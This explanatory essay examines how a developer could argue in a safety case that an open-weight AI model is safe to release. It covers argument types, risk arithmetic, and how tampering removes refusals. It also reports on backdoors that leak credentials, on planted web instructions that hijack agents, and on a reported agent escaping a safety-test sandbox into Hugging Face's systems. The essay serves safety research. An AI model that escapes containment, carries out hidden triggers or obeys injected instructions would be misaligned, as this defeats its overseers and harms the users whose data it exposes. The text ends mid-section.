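# Arguing that an open-weight AI model is safe to release

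## What a safety case is and what open-weight release means

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and change. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated operating environment, which consists of the users, tools, controls and surroundings the argument is meant to cover. Industries such as nuclear power and aviation have relied on safety cases for decades, and researchers, governments and AI companies have recently tried to apply the method to AI. For an open-weight release, the question is what a developer would have to show before publishing a finished model for download.

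*Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes releasing models in tiers and basing release decisions on demonstrated safety and contextual risk, no longer on ideology or precedent. This requires some agreement on what counts as demonstrating that a model is safe before its developer gives up control of it.

### Weights, and what people do with them

A modern AI model is a neural network, which consists of layers of small processing units joined by connections. Each connection has a numerical strength, called a weight. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights over an immense number of examples to reduce the network's errors, and the trained weights hold what the model has learned. Anyone with the file of weights, the software to run it and enough computing power can run the model. Making the file is the expensive part. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues,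 2026), which more than 100 experts helped to prepare, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

A developer can keep a model's weights private and let people use the model only in hosted form. A hosted model runs on its provider's servers, and users reach it through an app or an API, a programming interface that lets their own software send requests. The provider can see and filter those requests, close accounts or replace the model with a corrected one. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the weights on the internet and users run the model on their own machines. Many people call such models open source, usually wrongly. Bengio and colleagues point out that most developers who publish weights withhold the training code and data, and that Meta's Llama models also come with a restrictive licence. Publishing the weights is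 the larger step for safety, because no one can recall every copy.

Anyone with a copy of the model can change what it does. One way is fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new data or tasks, at a small fraction of the original cost. According to Bengio and colleagues, the Chinese developer DeepSeek reportedly fine-tuned its V3 model for about $10,000. Developers fine-tune their own models before release, partly to make them refuse harmful requests. Once the weights are public, a hospital can fine-tune the same model to write medical notes, a language community can adapt it to a minority language, and someone else can train it to stop refusing harmful requests. A changed version made by someone other than the developer is called a derivative.

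Scaffolding is software around a model that gives it tools, memory or repeated attempts without changing its weights. It might provide a calculator, or run code the model has written and return any error message so the model can try again. The same weights can therefore do more next year than they do today if someone writes better scaffolding.

There are still good reasons to publish a model's weights. Outside researchers can study the model closely, test it for flaws and build on it. People who handle sensitive records can run it on their own computers without sending them to a third party. Groups that could never afford a training run get a capable model to start from, and a firm or government with its own copy does not depend on a few providers for continued service.

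### The four components

Much of the later AI work on safety cases builds on *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024), where "frontier" means the most capable general-purpose systems. Safety cases began in industries where assurance had meant complying with design rules. A run of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s raised doubts about whether developers who complied had really thought about safety. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the first formal use of a safety case to the British nuclear industry in 1965. A developer who writes a safety case has to argue that the system is safe, and showing that the design meets a standard or that the tests were the best available is not enough.

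Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into scope, objectives, arguments and evidence.

The scope specifies which system the safety case applies to, with which safeguards, who can access it, and for how long. It must also specify which later changes the case covers and which would require a new one. Buhl and colleagues give fine-tuning after deployment as an example of such a change. They also say the scope must specify whether the developer releases the weights or offers only an API.

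An objective defines "safe enough" in terms a reviewer can check. It is often a threshold, stated as a given probability of a given amount of harm. Other industries commonly use two thresholds. Risk above the upper one is unacceptable, risk below the lower one is acceptable, and if the risk falls between them, the developer must take every reasonable measure to reduce it. An objective can also be a comparison. For example, developers of self-driving cars commonly commit to showing that the car is at least as safe as a human driver.

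The arguments are a hierarchy of claims that, if all true, imply that the system meets the objectives. A reviewer has to check both whether the claims imply that conclusion and whether each claim has enough evidence. The evidence includes test results, expert judgement, mathematical models, forecasts, and records of how the company makes its decisions. Reviewers may repeat some of the tests themselves.

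The burden of proof lies with the developer. The system counts as unsafe until the developer has argued convincingly that it is safe, so a developer that has looked for danger and found none still has to explain why its search would have found any that existed. Many AI developers have a safety framework, a general policy that sets capability thresholds and the precautions that go with them. In a safety case, the developer has to do more than comply with this framework. It also has to justify the thresholds and explain why a model below them is safe to deploy in the chosen way.

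In the usual procedure the developer writes the case, an independent party reviews it, and a board or regulator decides.

### A worked sketch

Buhl and colleagues fill in the four components for an imaginary model. It has a trillion parameters and was trained on text from the web using 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Further training on human feedback has made it helpful, harmless and honest. Anyone with a free online account can use it through an API. An AI assistant monitors activity and flags suspected violations of the usage policy to a member of staff. The scope also includes buffers for later improvement.

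The objective is that the system pose no unacceptable risk, which the sketch defines as a probability of 10⁻⁷ (one in ten million) or more per year of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths. A hundred systems, each just under that limit, would together carry a yearly risk of nearly one in 100,000. No one can confirm a rate this low by watching a model, even for a few decades, so the estimate has to rest on the safety case's argument.

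The sketch rests on an inability argument, which is that a model is safe because it could not cause the harm even if someone tried to use it that way. The developer names dangerous capabilities, sets a red line for each, and offers evidence that the model crosses none of them. A risk identification report supports the choice of capabilities, and a record of expert consultation supports where the lines are set. The remaining evidence is the developer's own evaluation report, a report from outside red-teamers (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses), and a forecast of what later enhancements might add.

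None of these documents yields a probability. Even if the model passes every test, inferring "the risk is below 10⁻⁷ a year" from "the model crosses no red line" requires judgement, and the inference could be wrong if the list of dangers has a gap or a line is in the wrong place. Buhl and colleagues offer the sketch as an illustration and do not claim that a case of this form would be sound, even for near-term systems. They also expect early safety cases to use looser objectives, stated in words or as capability thresholds.

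There is also no agreed figure for acceptable risk. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) gives 0.1% as an example of an acceptable chance of catastrophe over a deployment window, the period for which a certificate runs. If the window lasted a year, that would be ten thousand times more lenient than the figure in the sketch, for harms of roughly comparable size (the paper mentions thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage). Both figures are examples, but a model could meet the looser one and miss the stricter one by a wide margin.

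The imaginary model is also hosted. A developer that planned to publish the weights would have to remove the account requirement and the monitoring assistant from the safety case. Whether the case would still hold depends on how much its argument relied on them.

### Four families of argument

Clymer and colleagues sort the arguments a developer might use into four categories, which they introduce by asking why a robber would not steal a diamond.

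In an inability argument, the developer claims that a model cannot do a dangerous task. Clymer and colleagues define the claim to cover any realistic setting, including unmonitored servers with plenty of computing power and outright publication of the model. The developer supports it by testing what the model can do, even after fine-tuning it for the task. The argument doesn't depend on the developer maintaining anything after release, but the claim must stay true of whatever other people make out of the model.

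In a control argument, the developer concedes that the system might do serious harm if left to itself, and relies on restrictions such as monitoring or isolation from the internet. The developer has to show that neither the users nor the AI system can get around these restrictions. Such arguments depend entirely on conditions the developer must maintain, and Clymer and colleagues make secure weights a prerequisite for them.

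A trustworthiness argument says that a system able and free to cause harm will still reliably behave as its developer intends, for instance by following its rules even when a user tries to trick it into breaking them. The evidence is good behaviour across a wide variety of tests, which can mislead in two known ways. Users collectively may put far more effort into finding tricks than the testers did, and some inputs that cause disastrous behaviour are so rare that no tester finds them. The argument also requires that the model in use is the one the developer tested. A provider can ensure this on its own servers but not after releasing the weights, because anyone can then retrain the model and change the behaviour on which the argument rests.

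Finally, the head of a security service may vouch that the diamond is safe. Similarly, in a deference argument, the developer relies on AI advisers whose judgement of other AI systems is at least as reliable as that of human decision-makers. In 2024 Clymer and colleagues thought existing systems fell far short of this standard. Even a reliable adviser's verdict would apply only to the system and setting it had examined, so the developer would have to keep both unchanged or consult the adviser again.

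Clymer and colleagues expect developers to work through the families in this order as models grow more powerful. Buhl and colleagues also doubt that safety cases can rely on inability for long, because models that keep improving will eventually cross the dangerous thresholds. This order is awkward for developers of open-weight models, because inability arguments hold up best after the weights are published but are the first to stop working. A hosted provider whose model has become dangerous can turn to control, but a developer that has published the weights has given up that option.

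Besides the four families of argument, a developer may argue by comparison with another system, an idea Buhl and colleagues borrow from European railway regulation. A publisher of weights could try to show that its model adds little to what people can already obtain.

### The charge of false assurance

Critics within safety engineering have long argued that a safety case can make people feel safer than they are. Adequate safety cases are hard to write and review. Clymer and colleagues discuss a version of this objection from the engineer Nancy Leveson, that the argument may omit an important way for things to go wrong and a reviewer focused on what is written may not notice. Charles Haddon-Cave raised a similar concern in his review of an RAF Nimrod aircraft crash, and proposed replacing safety cases with "risk cases" to focus attention on possible failures. Clymer and colleagues propose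 using both, with outside experts arguing against the system as in a trial. Feakins and colleagues are unpersuaded, and note that industry authorities, including the British Ministry of Defence, have already reviewed and rejected risk cases.

Their own worry is "paper safety", in which the safety case is a bureaucratic exercise that confirms a decision already made. They think AI safety cases are at risk of this because most begin when the model is finished. An aircraft engine is safe to use because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and tests are only one part of the argument that it is safe. On this view, a proper safety case runs from the first design to decommissioning.

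Open-weight release makes that demand hard to meet at the end of a model's life, because a developer cannot decommission a model that strangers have copied. The developer can revise the safety case as it learns more, but it cannot make anyone install a corrected model. More of the work therefore has to happen before release. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) emphasizes design and training choices, which no one can revise after release, and warns against applying evaluation practices made for closed models without adapting them.

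Buhl and colleagues respond to the charge that safety cases give false assurance by saying that practitioners mostly consider them effective and that Britain recognises them as best practice. They concede that there is little empirical evidence either way and that the nature of risk makes it hard to produce. Practitioners' good opinion is some evidence, though weaker than a record of avoided accidents would be. They also formed it largely from experience with reactors, aircraft and railways, which operators can continue to monitor, inspect and shut down.

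## An operating environment that nobody can specify

A safety case for a nuclear reactor applies to one reactor on one site, with its own operators and inspection schedule. If the owner moved the reactor or dismissed the inspectors, the case would no longer show that the reactor was safe. A safety case for an AI system also depends on its setting. Clymer and colleagues count the ordinary software around the model and the people who run it, such as contractors who review flagged outputs, as part of the system. They ask the developer to justify its claims about the setting before it argues about the model's behaviour. These might include claims that the weights are secure, or that companies allowed to fine-tune the model will follow the terms of service.

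Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote templates for safety arguments about autonomous systems, commissioned by a British defence laboratory. They treat any claim that a developer asserts without justification as an assumption, and they call a reason why a claim might not hold a "defeater". A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe that the claim is false, while an undercutting defeater is only a reason to doubt it. A wrong assumption about the operating environment undercuts the safety case, because it removes a reason to think the model is safe without showing that the model is dangerous. That can be enough to defeat the case, since the burden of proof lies with the developer.

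### What each condition becomes after release

The table lists conditions that might appear in the scope of a hosted deployment, with what remains of each once the weights are public.

| Condition in the scope | Hosted model | After the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Who has access | The provider registers users and can refuse some of them | Anyone who has the file and enough computing power |
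| Tools | The provider decides which tools the model can use on its service | Each operator connects whatever it likes |
| Monitoring | The provider can log and screen requests | The developer cannot see private use |
| Usage limits | The provider caps the number of requests per account | Only the operator's hardware sets a limit |
| Terms of use | The provider can cut off anyone who breaks them | The developer has a licence, which it can try to enforce in court |
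| Account bans | The provider closes the account | No account exists |
| Correction | The provider replaces the model for all users | The developer posts a new version, and each operator decides whether to install it |
| Withdrawal | The provider switches the model off | The developer can stop its own downloads, but existing copies keep working |
| End date for review | The provider can stop the service if the case no longer holds | The date passes and the copies keep running |

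A hosted provider can choose which users to admit, but a published model is available to everyone. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, from the AI safety social enterprise Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, distinguishes four types of actor. Ordinary users rely on ready-made software and published tricks. Skilled developers can fine-tune a model on a single machine, and professional teams can retrain it fully and build agents around it. Well-resourced actors have money, data and computing power comparable to the developer's own. If a professional team removes a model's safeguards and posts the result, an ordinary user only has to download it. A safety case therefore cannot assume that unskilled people will have only the version the developer released.

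Hardware still restricts access to some extent. Running and fine-tuning the largest models takes substantial computing power and expertise, so Concordia AI and Z.AI expect misuse of frontier open-weight models to be concentrated among well-resourced actors. A safety case could rely on this for a while, but the developer does not control the price of computing, and the restriction weakens whenever someone finds a cheaper way to run the model.

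Developers can partly make up for the lack of monitoring by studying abuse of comparable hosted systems to infer what people may be doing with downloaded ones, examining derivatives that others have posted publicly, and sharing warnings about incidents. Concordia AI and Z.AI recommend all three methods but concede that they do not fully replace monitoring. The methods can reveal types of misuse, but not how often it happens on private machines.

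Licences are a weak replacement for terms of service. *Beyond the Binary* cites the alleged use of Meta's models for Chinese military purposes, which the licence explicitly prohibited. A provider can end the service the same day it discovers a breach, but a publisher has to identify the user and find a court with authority over them, and the user can keep running the model in the meantime.

Withdrawing a model still has some value. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* points out that halting downloads can slow a model's spread, and that a developer can make it obsolete sooner by offering a safer replacement. These measures work best on people who want a good product, because someone who wants the withdrawn version for its flaws has no reason to switch.

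Nobody can enforce an end date on the deployment of a published model. Clymer and colleagues want auditors to keep checking whether a safety case holds and to revoke the certificate if new evidence invalidates it. They also want regulators to reassess a system before extending its deployment window, as regulators do when they renew certificates in other industries. For a published model, revoking the certificate would not stop anyone from using the copies, so the argument has to cover years in which other people improve the scaffolding. Risk also accumulates, so a 0.1% yearly chance of catastrophe comes to about 1% over ten years, even if nothing about the model or its surroundings changes.

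Concordia AI and Z.AI acknowledge that even with a hosted model, customers can sometimes override the guardrails through a fine-tuning service, and providers see little of what customers do with the answers. A safety case for a hosted model can therefore rest on assumptions that turn out to be wrong, but a provider that discovers this can tighten the conditions or stop the service.

### Adding up risk across settings

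For a hosted model, the developer can try to bound the risk in a known set of settings. For an open-weight model, it has two options. It can show that the model is safe in every setting likely to occur, or it can estimate the total risk across settings. The estimate would take this form:

R = n₁p₁ + n₂p₂ + … + nₖpₖ

Here n₁ is the number of deployments in the first setting during a year, and p₁ is the chance that a given one causes severe harm that year. The other terms are defined the same way for the other settings. R is the expected number of severe incidents per year.

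Suppose there are three settings and the safety case sets a limit of 0.001 expected incidents per year. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Setting | Deployments | Chance of severe harm per deployment per year | Expected incidents per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office assistant without tools | 100,000 | 1 in 1 billion | 0.0001 |
| Coding agent with internet access | 10,000 | 1 in 100 million | 0.0001 |
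| Model without safeguards, equipped for attacks | 1 to 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.00001 to 0.01 |

If the model is hosted, and account checks and bans keep attack deployments to ten or fewer, the total is at most 0.0003 and the model meets the limit. If the weights are public, the total could be anywhere from 0.00021 to 0.0102. The model meets the limit only if there are 80 or fewer attack deployments. Those 80 would be fewer than one in a thousand deployments, and their operators would have good reason to hide.

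No available count is enough to establish how an open-weight model is deployed. A download counter records how often people fetched a file, but one download might end up on a thousand machines or on none. The developer could survey companies that use its model, but would miss the deployments that contribute most to the sum.

The developer can avoid counting the deployments in each setting by treating every deployment as if it were in the most dangerous one. If N is the total number of deployments and p is the chance of severe harm in that setting, then R cannot exceed N × p, whatever the mix of uses. With at most a million deployments, a p of one in a billion would keep R within 0.001. The developer then needs only a generous upper limit on N, but the standard for the worst setting is ten thousand times stricter than the figure in the table. Observation cannot confirm a chance that small,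 so the developer would have to argue that the model lacks the ability to cause the harm and that its testers have not overlooked a worse setting.

Concordia AI and Z.AI reach a similar conclusion without the arithmetic. They recommend more conservative triggers for evaluating an open-weight model before release, because restricted access and built-in safeguards reduce some of the risk from a hosted model. They do not say how much more conservative the triggers should be. The example suggests that a general figure is hard to give because it depends on how much the lost restrictions were reducing the risk.

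### The same weights inside larger systems

The settings in the example differ partly in what the operator has connected to the model. A developer tests the model with whatever tools its testers attach. Operators may add a search engine, a way to run code, a store of private records or other AI models, and each addition changes what can go wrong. With search, the model can use information it did not learn in training. If it can run code, a mistaken answer can delete a database. A model with access to private records can leak them, and if it also reads web pages, a stranger can plant instructions in a page to try to make it send the records out. Testing the model with only the records or only the web pages would not reveal that danger.

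Clymer and colleagues deal with such combinations in two steps. The developer first divides the whole system into subsystems and assesses whether each could cause an unacceptable outcome on its own, then looks for harm that could arise from their interactions. A publisher of weights can do much of the first step for the bare model. In the second step, it can try some plausible combinations, but it does not know which other subsystems people will build.

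NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance for AI Safety* makes the related point, in defence of open models, that safety depends on all the components around an AI agent, including its permissions, guardrails and logs, and not just on whether the weights are open. NVIDIA has an interest in this argument because it makes AI chips and publishes its own models, but the observation is sound. It also makes a safety case for published weights harder to write, because the operator supplies most of these components and can leave them out.

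Other industries have a procedure for assuring a part before anyone knows where it will be used. ISO 26262, the international standard for the functional safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, calls such a part a "safety element out of context". Suppose a company makes a chip that might be used in the brakes of several cars. The company writes down the safety requirements it expects the chip to face and what it assumes about the surrounding system, for instance that a separate circuit will cut the power if the chip stops responding. It designs and tests the chip against these assumptions and passes them on with the product. The carmaker must then check those assumptions against the actual vehicle. If the vehicle has no such circuit, someone must change the vehicle or the chip, or show that the difference does not matter.

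Bloomfield and colleagues make the same division in their templates. They have one template for a sensor that uses machine learning and another for a safety monitor that guards against the sensor's errors, and they treat the combined performance separately. Good results for the sensor count as evidence that the vehicle is safe only once someone has justified that inference.

A model developer could copy the chipmaker's half of this arrangement by stating that its model is safe to use if, for example, a filter screens the inputs, a person approves every payment and no outsider can write to the records the model reads. But it can't rely on every user to do the other half, which is to check that these conditions hold. A hospital or a bank may have legal or commercial reasons to check them, but a hobbyist may never read the list and an attacker will break the conditions on purpose. The developer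 also may not hear about it when an assumption fails. Component assurance can therefore support an argument about accidents among careful operators, but it offers very little against misuse.

Regulation fills a small part of the gap. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* states that a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes its provider, under the code of practice that accompanies the EU's AI Act, if the changes significantly alter the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Connecting unchanged weights to a search engine would not obviously count as modifying the model, although other laws may apply to the finished product.

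Open weights have an advantage for an operator that does check. The Entrepreneur opinion piece *Nvidia's Open Weight Letter Is More About AI Sovereignty Than Anything* notes that downloaded weights stay fixed until the company using them chooses to change them, whereas an update to a hosted model can alter its behaviour and force customers to repeat their tests. A hospital could therefore write a better safety case for its own system. This does not solve the publisher's problem, because its decision to release affects every deployment, and most of them will have no safety case.

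### What Microsoft and NVIDIA ask of the deploying organisation

More organisations are taking on this role. *Unlocking the Weights* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Cooley, reports that companies are increasingly adding open-weight models as fees for hosted models rise. In October 2026 Microsoft and NVIDIA published joint guidance for these companies. Scovetta's *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments* (2026) announced it as a shared taxonomy of risks with evaluations and controls.

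According to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*, Microsoft and NVIDIA warn in their guidance that an organisation running an open-weight model on its own infrastructure may have to supply the safety and security controls that a provider would otherwise handle. They tell organisations to judge a system's risk by the model, its use and the safeguards around it, not only by whether the weights are open. Their taxonomy has five broad categories of risk (cybersecurity, data protection, content, interaction between people and AI, and bias) and 30 narrower types.

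An organisation first needs to find out what it has downloaded. Someone may have altered or repackaged the model, so the two companies advise checking a cryptographic signature, which confirms that the file matches the one the developer published. If a model has no signature, the organisation should record its integrity as an open risk. Behavioural tests cannot replace this check, because a model may contain a backdoor, a harmful behaviour that stays dormant until a trigger appears. Help Net Security describes an experiment in which the security firm ProjectDiscovery hid a backdoor in a small open-weight model from Alibaba, using only a public dataset and a rented graphics processor. When the researchers ran the model through a coding tool, the trigger caused it to disclose a project's credentials.

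The experiment shows that such an attack is feasible, but not that it is common. *tech extra the model you downloaded*, from the newsletter siliconsandstudio, notes that no public evidence establishes a hidden backdoor in any named Chinese open-weight model. It adds that a buyer who screens only by country of origin could still receive a tampered file from a domestic supplier. A signature would not help if the original developer had planted the backdoor, because the file would still match the signature.

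After deployment, the organisation should watch for new variants, changes to the repositories that distribute the model, new methods of misuse and newly reported vulnerabilities. Microsoft and NVIDIA also recommend layers of protection that the organisation can update quickly, such as input filters, output moderation, access restrictions, rate limits and human oversight. The developer had to exclude much the same controls from its scope when it released the model, but a conscientious operator can restore many of them for its own users.

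Enterprises are not obliged to follow the guidance, however. It concentrates on models, and later papers are planned on the systems and applications around them. NVIDIA has since made some of the checking easier. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* (2026) reports that on 1 December NVIDIA launched Model Risk Bench, a freely available set of tools for finding a model's weaknesses, training it further to reduce them and measuring the effect. A publisher could cite such tools as evidence that operators can protect models well, but would need other evidence that operators use them.

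### Shared flaws and late corrections

Accidents can happen without an attacker. If a few open-weight models underlie a large share of products, a bias or security flaw in one of them will appear in many products at once. Concordia AI and Z.AI warn that this can produce correlated and cascading failures.

Correlation between failures matters even when it doesn't change the average number of failures. Suppose 1,000 hospital systems each have a one-in-1,000 chance of failing in a given year. If the failures are independent, about one system fails per year, and neighbouring hospitals can take its patients. If the whole risk comes from a single shared flaw, the average is still one failure per year, but all the systems fail together about once in a thousand years and none fail in the other years. The sum R from the earlier example is the same in both cases, so a safety case based on R alone would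 not reflect this difference.

Products built on one hosted model share its flaws as well, but the provider can fix a flaw for all its customers at once. The developer of an open-weight model can only publish a corrected version. Some operators will not learn of it, and others will hesitate to change a system that works. Operators that have fine-tuned the old version will usually have to repeat the fine-tuning and testing on the new one. For this reason, siliconsandstudio advises company boards to track how long it takes to replace a model under stress.

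Announcing a correction can even increase the risk to anyone who installs it late, because it may show attackers the old version's weaknesses. Help Net Security reports that Microsoft and NVIDIA urge enterprises to act promptly for this reason, and to keep filters and access controls that they can change faster than anyone can retrain and redistribute a model.

Some faults arise after release. *Beyond the Binary* describes well-meaning users who accidentally weaken a model's safety training while fine-tuning it, and notes that standard evaluations often fail to detect the change. The UK AI Security Institute considers filters published alongside a model trivial to disable but still useful against accidental harm and unsophisticated misuse. An operator who wants a safe product has little motive to disable them, so a developer can rely on them to some extent in the part of a safety case that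 deals with accidents.

### The dispute over loss of control

Loss of control means that an AI system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and they cannot stop it. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* excludes this from the risks it identifies for open-weight models, citing a lack of substantial evidence that open release makes loss of control worse than proprietary release does. Concordia AI and Z.AI say they will add it if such evidence appears.

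The best-known recent incident fits their position. In July 2026 an agent built on OpenAI's models escaped the isolated environment of a safety test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for download. Shivam points out in *Open AI models gain industry support, but security commitments diverge* that the model was by all accounts closed. Keeping the weights private did not contain the agent. AsiaOne's *Nvidia, Microsoft and other tech giants back open-source AI models* (2026) adds that Hugging Face said it had to defend itself with a Chinese open model because closed models restrict cybersecurity work.

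One incident cannot settle the comparison, though. It shows that closed models can escape a test, but it doesn't show how an open-weight model of similar ability would have behaved, or how people would have dealt with it once thousands of strangers had copies. After the incident, American lawmakers proposed requiring a "kill switch" for AI models. A provider could use one to shut down a model it hosts, but the switch would work on a downloaded copy only if the operator left it in place. As Shivam notes, users can keep running an open-weight model after its developer withdraws it.

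Clymer and colleagues suggest that a developer's safety case might need to defend, among other claims, the claim that the weights will not leave the server. Open release makes that claim false from the start. A system would not have to steal its own weights to keep running after its operator shut it down, because it could download them from a public website. It would still need computing power and the ability to set itself up there. If the model plainly lacks that ability, the public copies add little to this danger.

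A list of risks that open release is known to increase can reasonably leave out loss of control until there is evidence for it. A safety case should not, because the developer has to show that the system is safe, and we already know that released weights cannot be recalled. The developer should therefore address loss of control, at least by testing whether the model could sustain itself without human help.

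Concordia AI and Z.AI do adopt a set of "red lines" from a companion framework, including some for loss of control, and call for developers to suspend the release of any model that crosses one. They say that if a model crosses a line only after release, the wider ecosystem has to respond, since the developer cannot reverse the release.

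## Modification after release, and safeguards meant to survive it

When engineers change a safety-critical system, they have to check which parts of its safety case still hold. *An Approach to Maintaining Safety Case Evidence After A System Change* (Jaradat and Graydon, 2014) proposes a way to automate part of this check. Each piece of evidence carries a list of the design documents it came from and their version numbers. If an engineer updates a document from version 1.0 to 1.1, software can flag every result that still depends on version 1.0. The paper's example is a fuel monitor for heavy road vehicles, where an empty tank is dangerous because the engine powers the steering and brakes. If an engineer merges two of the monitor's software processes, someone has to repeat the earlier check that the processes cannot lock up, because its result may no longer hold.

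This works if whoever changes the system maintains the safety case or reports the change to someone who does. People who modify an open-weight model usually do neither. The developer ran its safety tests on the released file, so the evidence is out of date for every derivative, and the developer doesn't know that most of them exist. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) lists several changes besides fine-tuning that can impair safety, such as merging a model with another one, deleting some of its weights, or storing the weights less precisely. People often make these changes for innocent reasons, such as running the model on a cheaper machine.

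Jaradat and Graydon mention a second technique but leave it for others to develop. Engineers can structure the argument in advance so that the changes they expect will affect as little of it as possible. A publisher of weights can rely only on this technique. The publisher's claims must be true of a whole range of derivatives, from the released file to the most dangerous version that someone might plausibly make. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) takes this position on the company's own open-weight models, and calls for tests of a "reasonable range" of the ways a malicious party could modify them. How far that range should extend depends on how easily the safeguards can be removed and who would make the effort to remove them.

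### How easily refusals come off

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested how well refusal training survives modification. It subjected each of 21 open-weight models, with up to 8 billion parameters, to nine kinds of tampering, with 40 trials of each kind. It scored the models' answers to harmful requests on a scale from 0 to 1, with higher scores for answers that complied and were more specific and convincing. For every model, at least one kind of tampering produced a score above 0.74.

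A high score alone could mislead, because some modifications damage a model so badly that it agrees to every request but can carry out few of them. For the 0.74 figure, Hossain and colleagues therefore counted only versions that had lost no more than 10% of their score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning.

OpenAI obtained a similar result with a much larger model. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) reduced gpt-oss-120b's refusal rate on unsafe requests to nearly zero while maintaining its score on a difficult science test. They did this deliberately and with expert knowledge, but users can also weaken refusals by accident.

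Developers also can't assume that a result for one family of models applies to another. Hossain and colleagues compared models before and after the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. They found signs that this training affected resistance to tampering in opposite directions for Meta's Llama-3 models and Alibaba's Qwen3 models.

### The safety gap

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI, measured how much dangerous capability a model's refusals hide. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* defines the safety gap as the difference in dangerous capability between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them. They tested Llama-3 models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters and Qwen-2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion.

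The ideal test would put realistic dangerous questions to a model and compare its answers with those of experts. Dombrowski and colleagues know of no such test, and publishing one would be a hazard in itself. They multiplied two simpler measures instead:

effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance

Accuracy is the share of correct answers on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), a set of nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions. The questions are harmless, but they test knowledge of biology, chemistry and computer security that would also help an attacker. Compliance is the share of openly dangerous requests that the model answers instead of refusing.

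In the Llama-3 family, accuracy in biology rose from about 55% for the smallest model to about 85% for the largest, and removing the safeguards hardly changed it. But most of the original models answered fewer than 5% of the dangerous requests, while models without safeguards answered up to 95%. If we multiply accuracy by these two compliance rates, the result rises from 0.03 to 0.52 for the smallest model and from 0.04 to 0.81 for the largest. The increase is about 0.50 for the smallest model and 0.77 for the largest.

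The measured gap grew with model size in both families. The original models' scores stayed roughly flat, because larger models know more but also refuse more reliably. A developer that tested only the released versions would therefore see little increase in danger from one generation to the next, even though each generation was more dangerous than the last once someone removed its refusals.

The trend is more trustworthy than the absolute scores. Each question has four possible answers, so a model that knew nothing would get about a quarter right by guessing and, with 95% compliance, would score 0.24. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that a model may be worse at answering dangerous questions than harmless ones, in which case multiplying accuracy by compliance overstates the danger. They also found that fine-tuning away the refusals lowered accuracy on ordinary trivia questions by 10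 to 30 percentage points, though the loss was smaller in larger models and a different removal technique avoided most of it. They studied only two model families, and neither had safeguards designed to resist removal.

### One skilled person's derivative

Concordia AI and Z.AI distinguish four types of actor. Most people are ordinary users, who cannot remove a safeguard themselves but can download a version that someone more skilled has posted. Suppose one user in 100,000 is able and willing to remove a model's refusals and post the result. A million users would include about ten such people, and the rest would need only one of them. Each later user would only have to download the modified model, however much the first person spent on modifying it. The developer should therefore judge a safeguard by whether it withstands the most capable person who is likely to share the result.

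Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards, and that platforms that distribute models struggle to identify the ones that break their rules. They also report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

People are less certain to share a modified model when the modification is specialised. Many people dislike refusals for ordinary reasons, such as wanting help with a violent scene in a novel, so somebody will almost certainly publish a version that doesn't refuse. A group that had spent months teaching a model about weapons would have less reason to share it and good reason to keep it secret. A safety case should therefore treat trained refusals as absent for all four kinds of actor, but it can treat restored weapons knowledge as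 confined, at first, to those who restored it.

### Fine-tuning through a provider

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) point out in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* that hosted models have the same weakness if customers can fine-tune them. A provider can screen the training data, but attackers have found ways to disguise harmful data as harmless. If fine-tuning defeats the safeguards of both kinds of model, it may seem unfair to hold only the open-weight developer responsible for modified versions.

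The objection is right about the hosted provider's obligations. If the provider sells fine-tuning, its safety case has to cover the models customers make, and testing the original model is not enough. However, the provider has more ways to meet this obligation than a publisher of weights would. Hossain and colleagues group defences by whether they act before a model becomes available, while someone fine-tunes it, or afterwards. A publisher of weights can use only the first kind, while a hosted provider can use all three. For instance, the provider can mix safety examples into the customer's training data, or repair the finished model before anyone uses it.

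The customer's fine-tuned version also normally stays on the provider's servers, so the customer can misuse it but cannot post the file for others to download, and the provider can delete it. Fine-tuning services weaken the case for hosted models without strengthening the case for publishing weights.

### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

If refusals are so easy to remove, a developer can try to keep the model from learning dangerous information. A model acquires most of its knowledge in pre-training, the first and longest stage, in which it learns to predict text from an enormous collection. A developer can filter the dangerous material out of that collection before training begins. An attacker then has to train the model on the missing information, which should take more work than removing its refusals.

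O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested the idea on biology in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They used an unfiltered collection of text for one model and filtered versions of it for the others.

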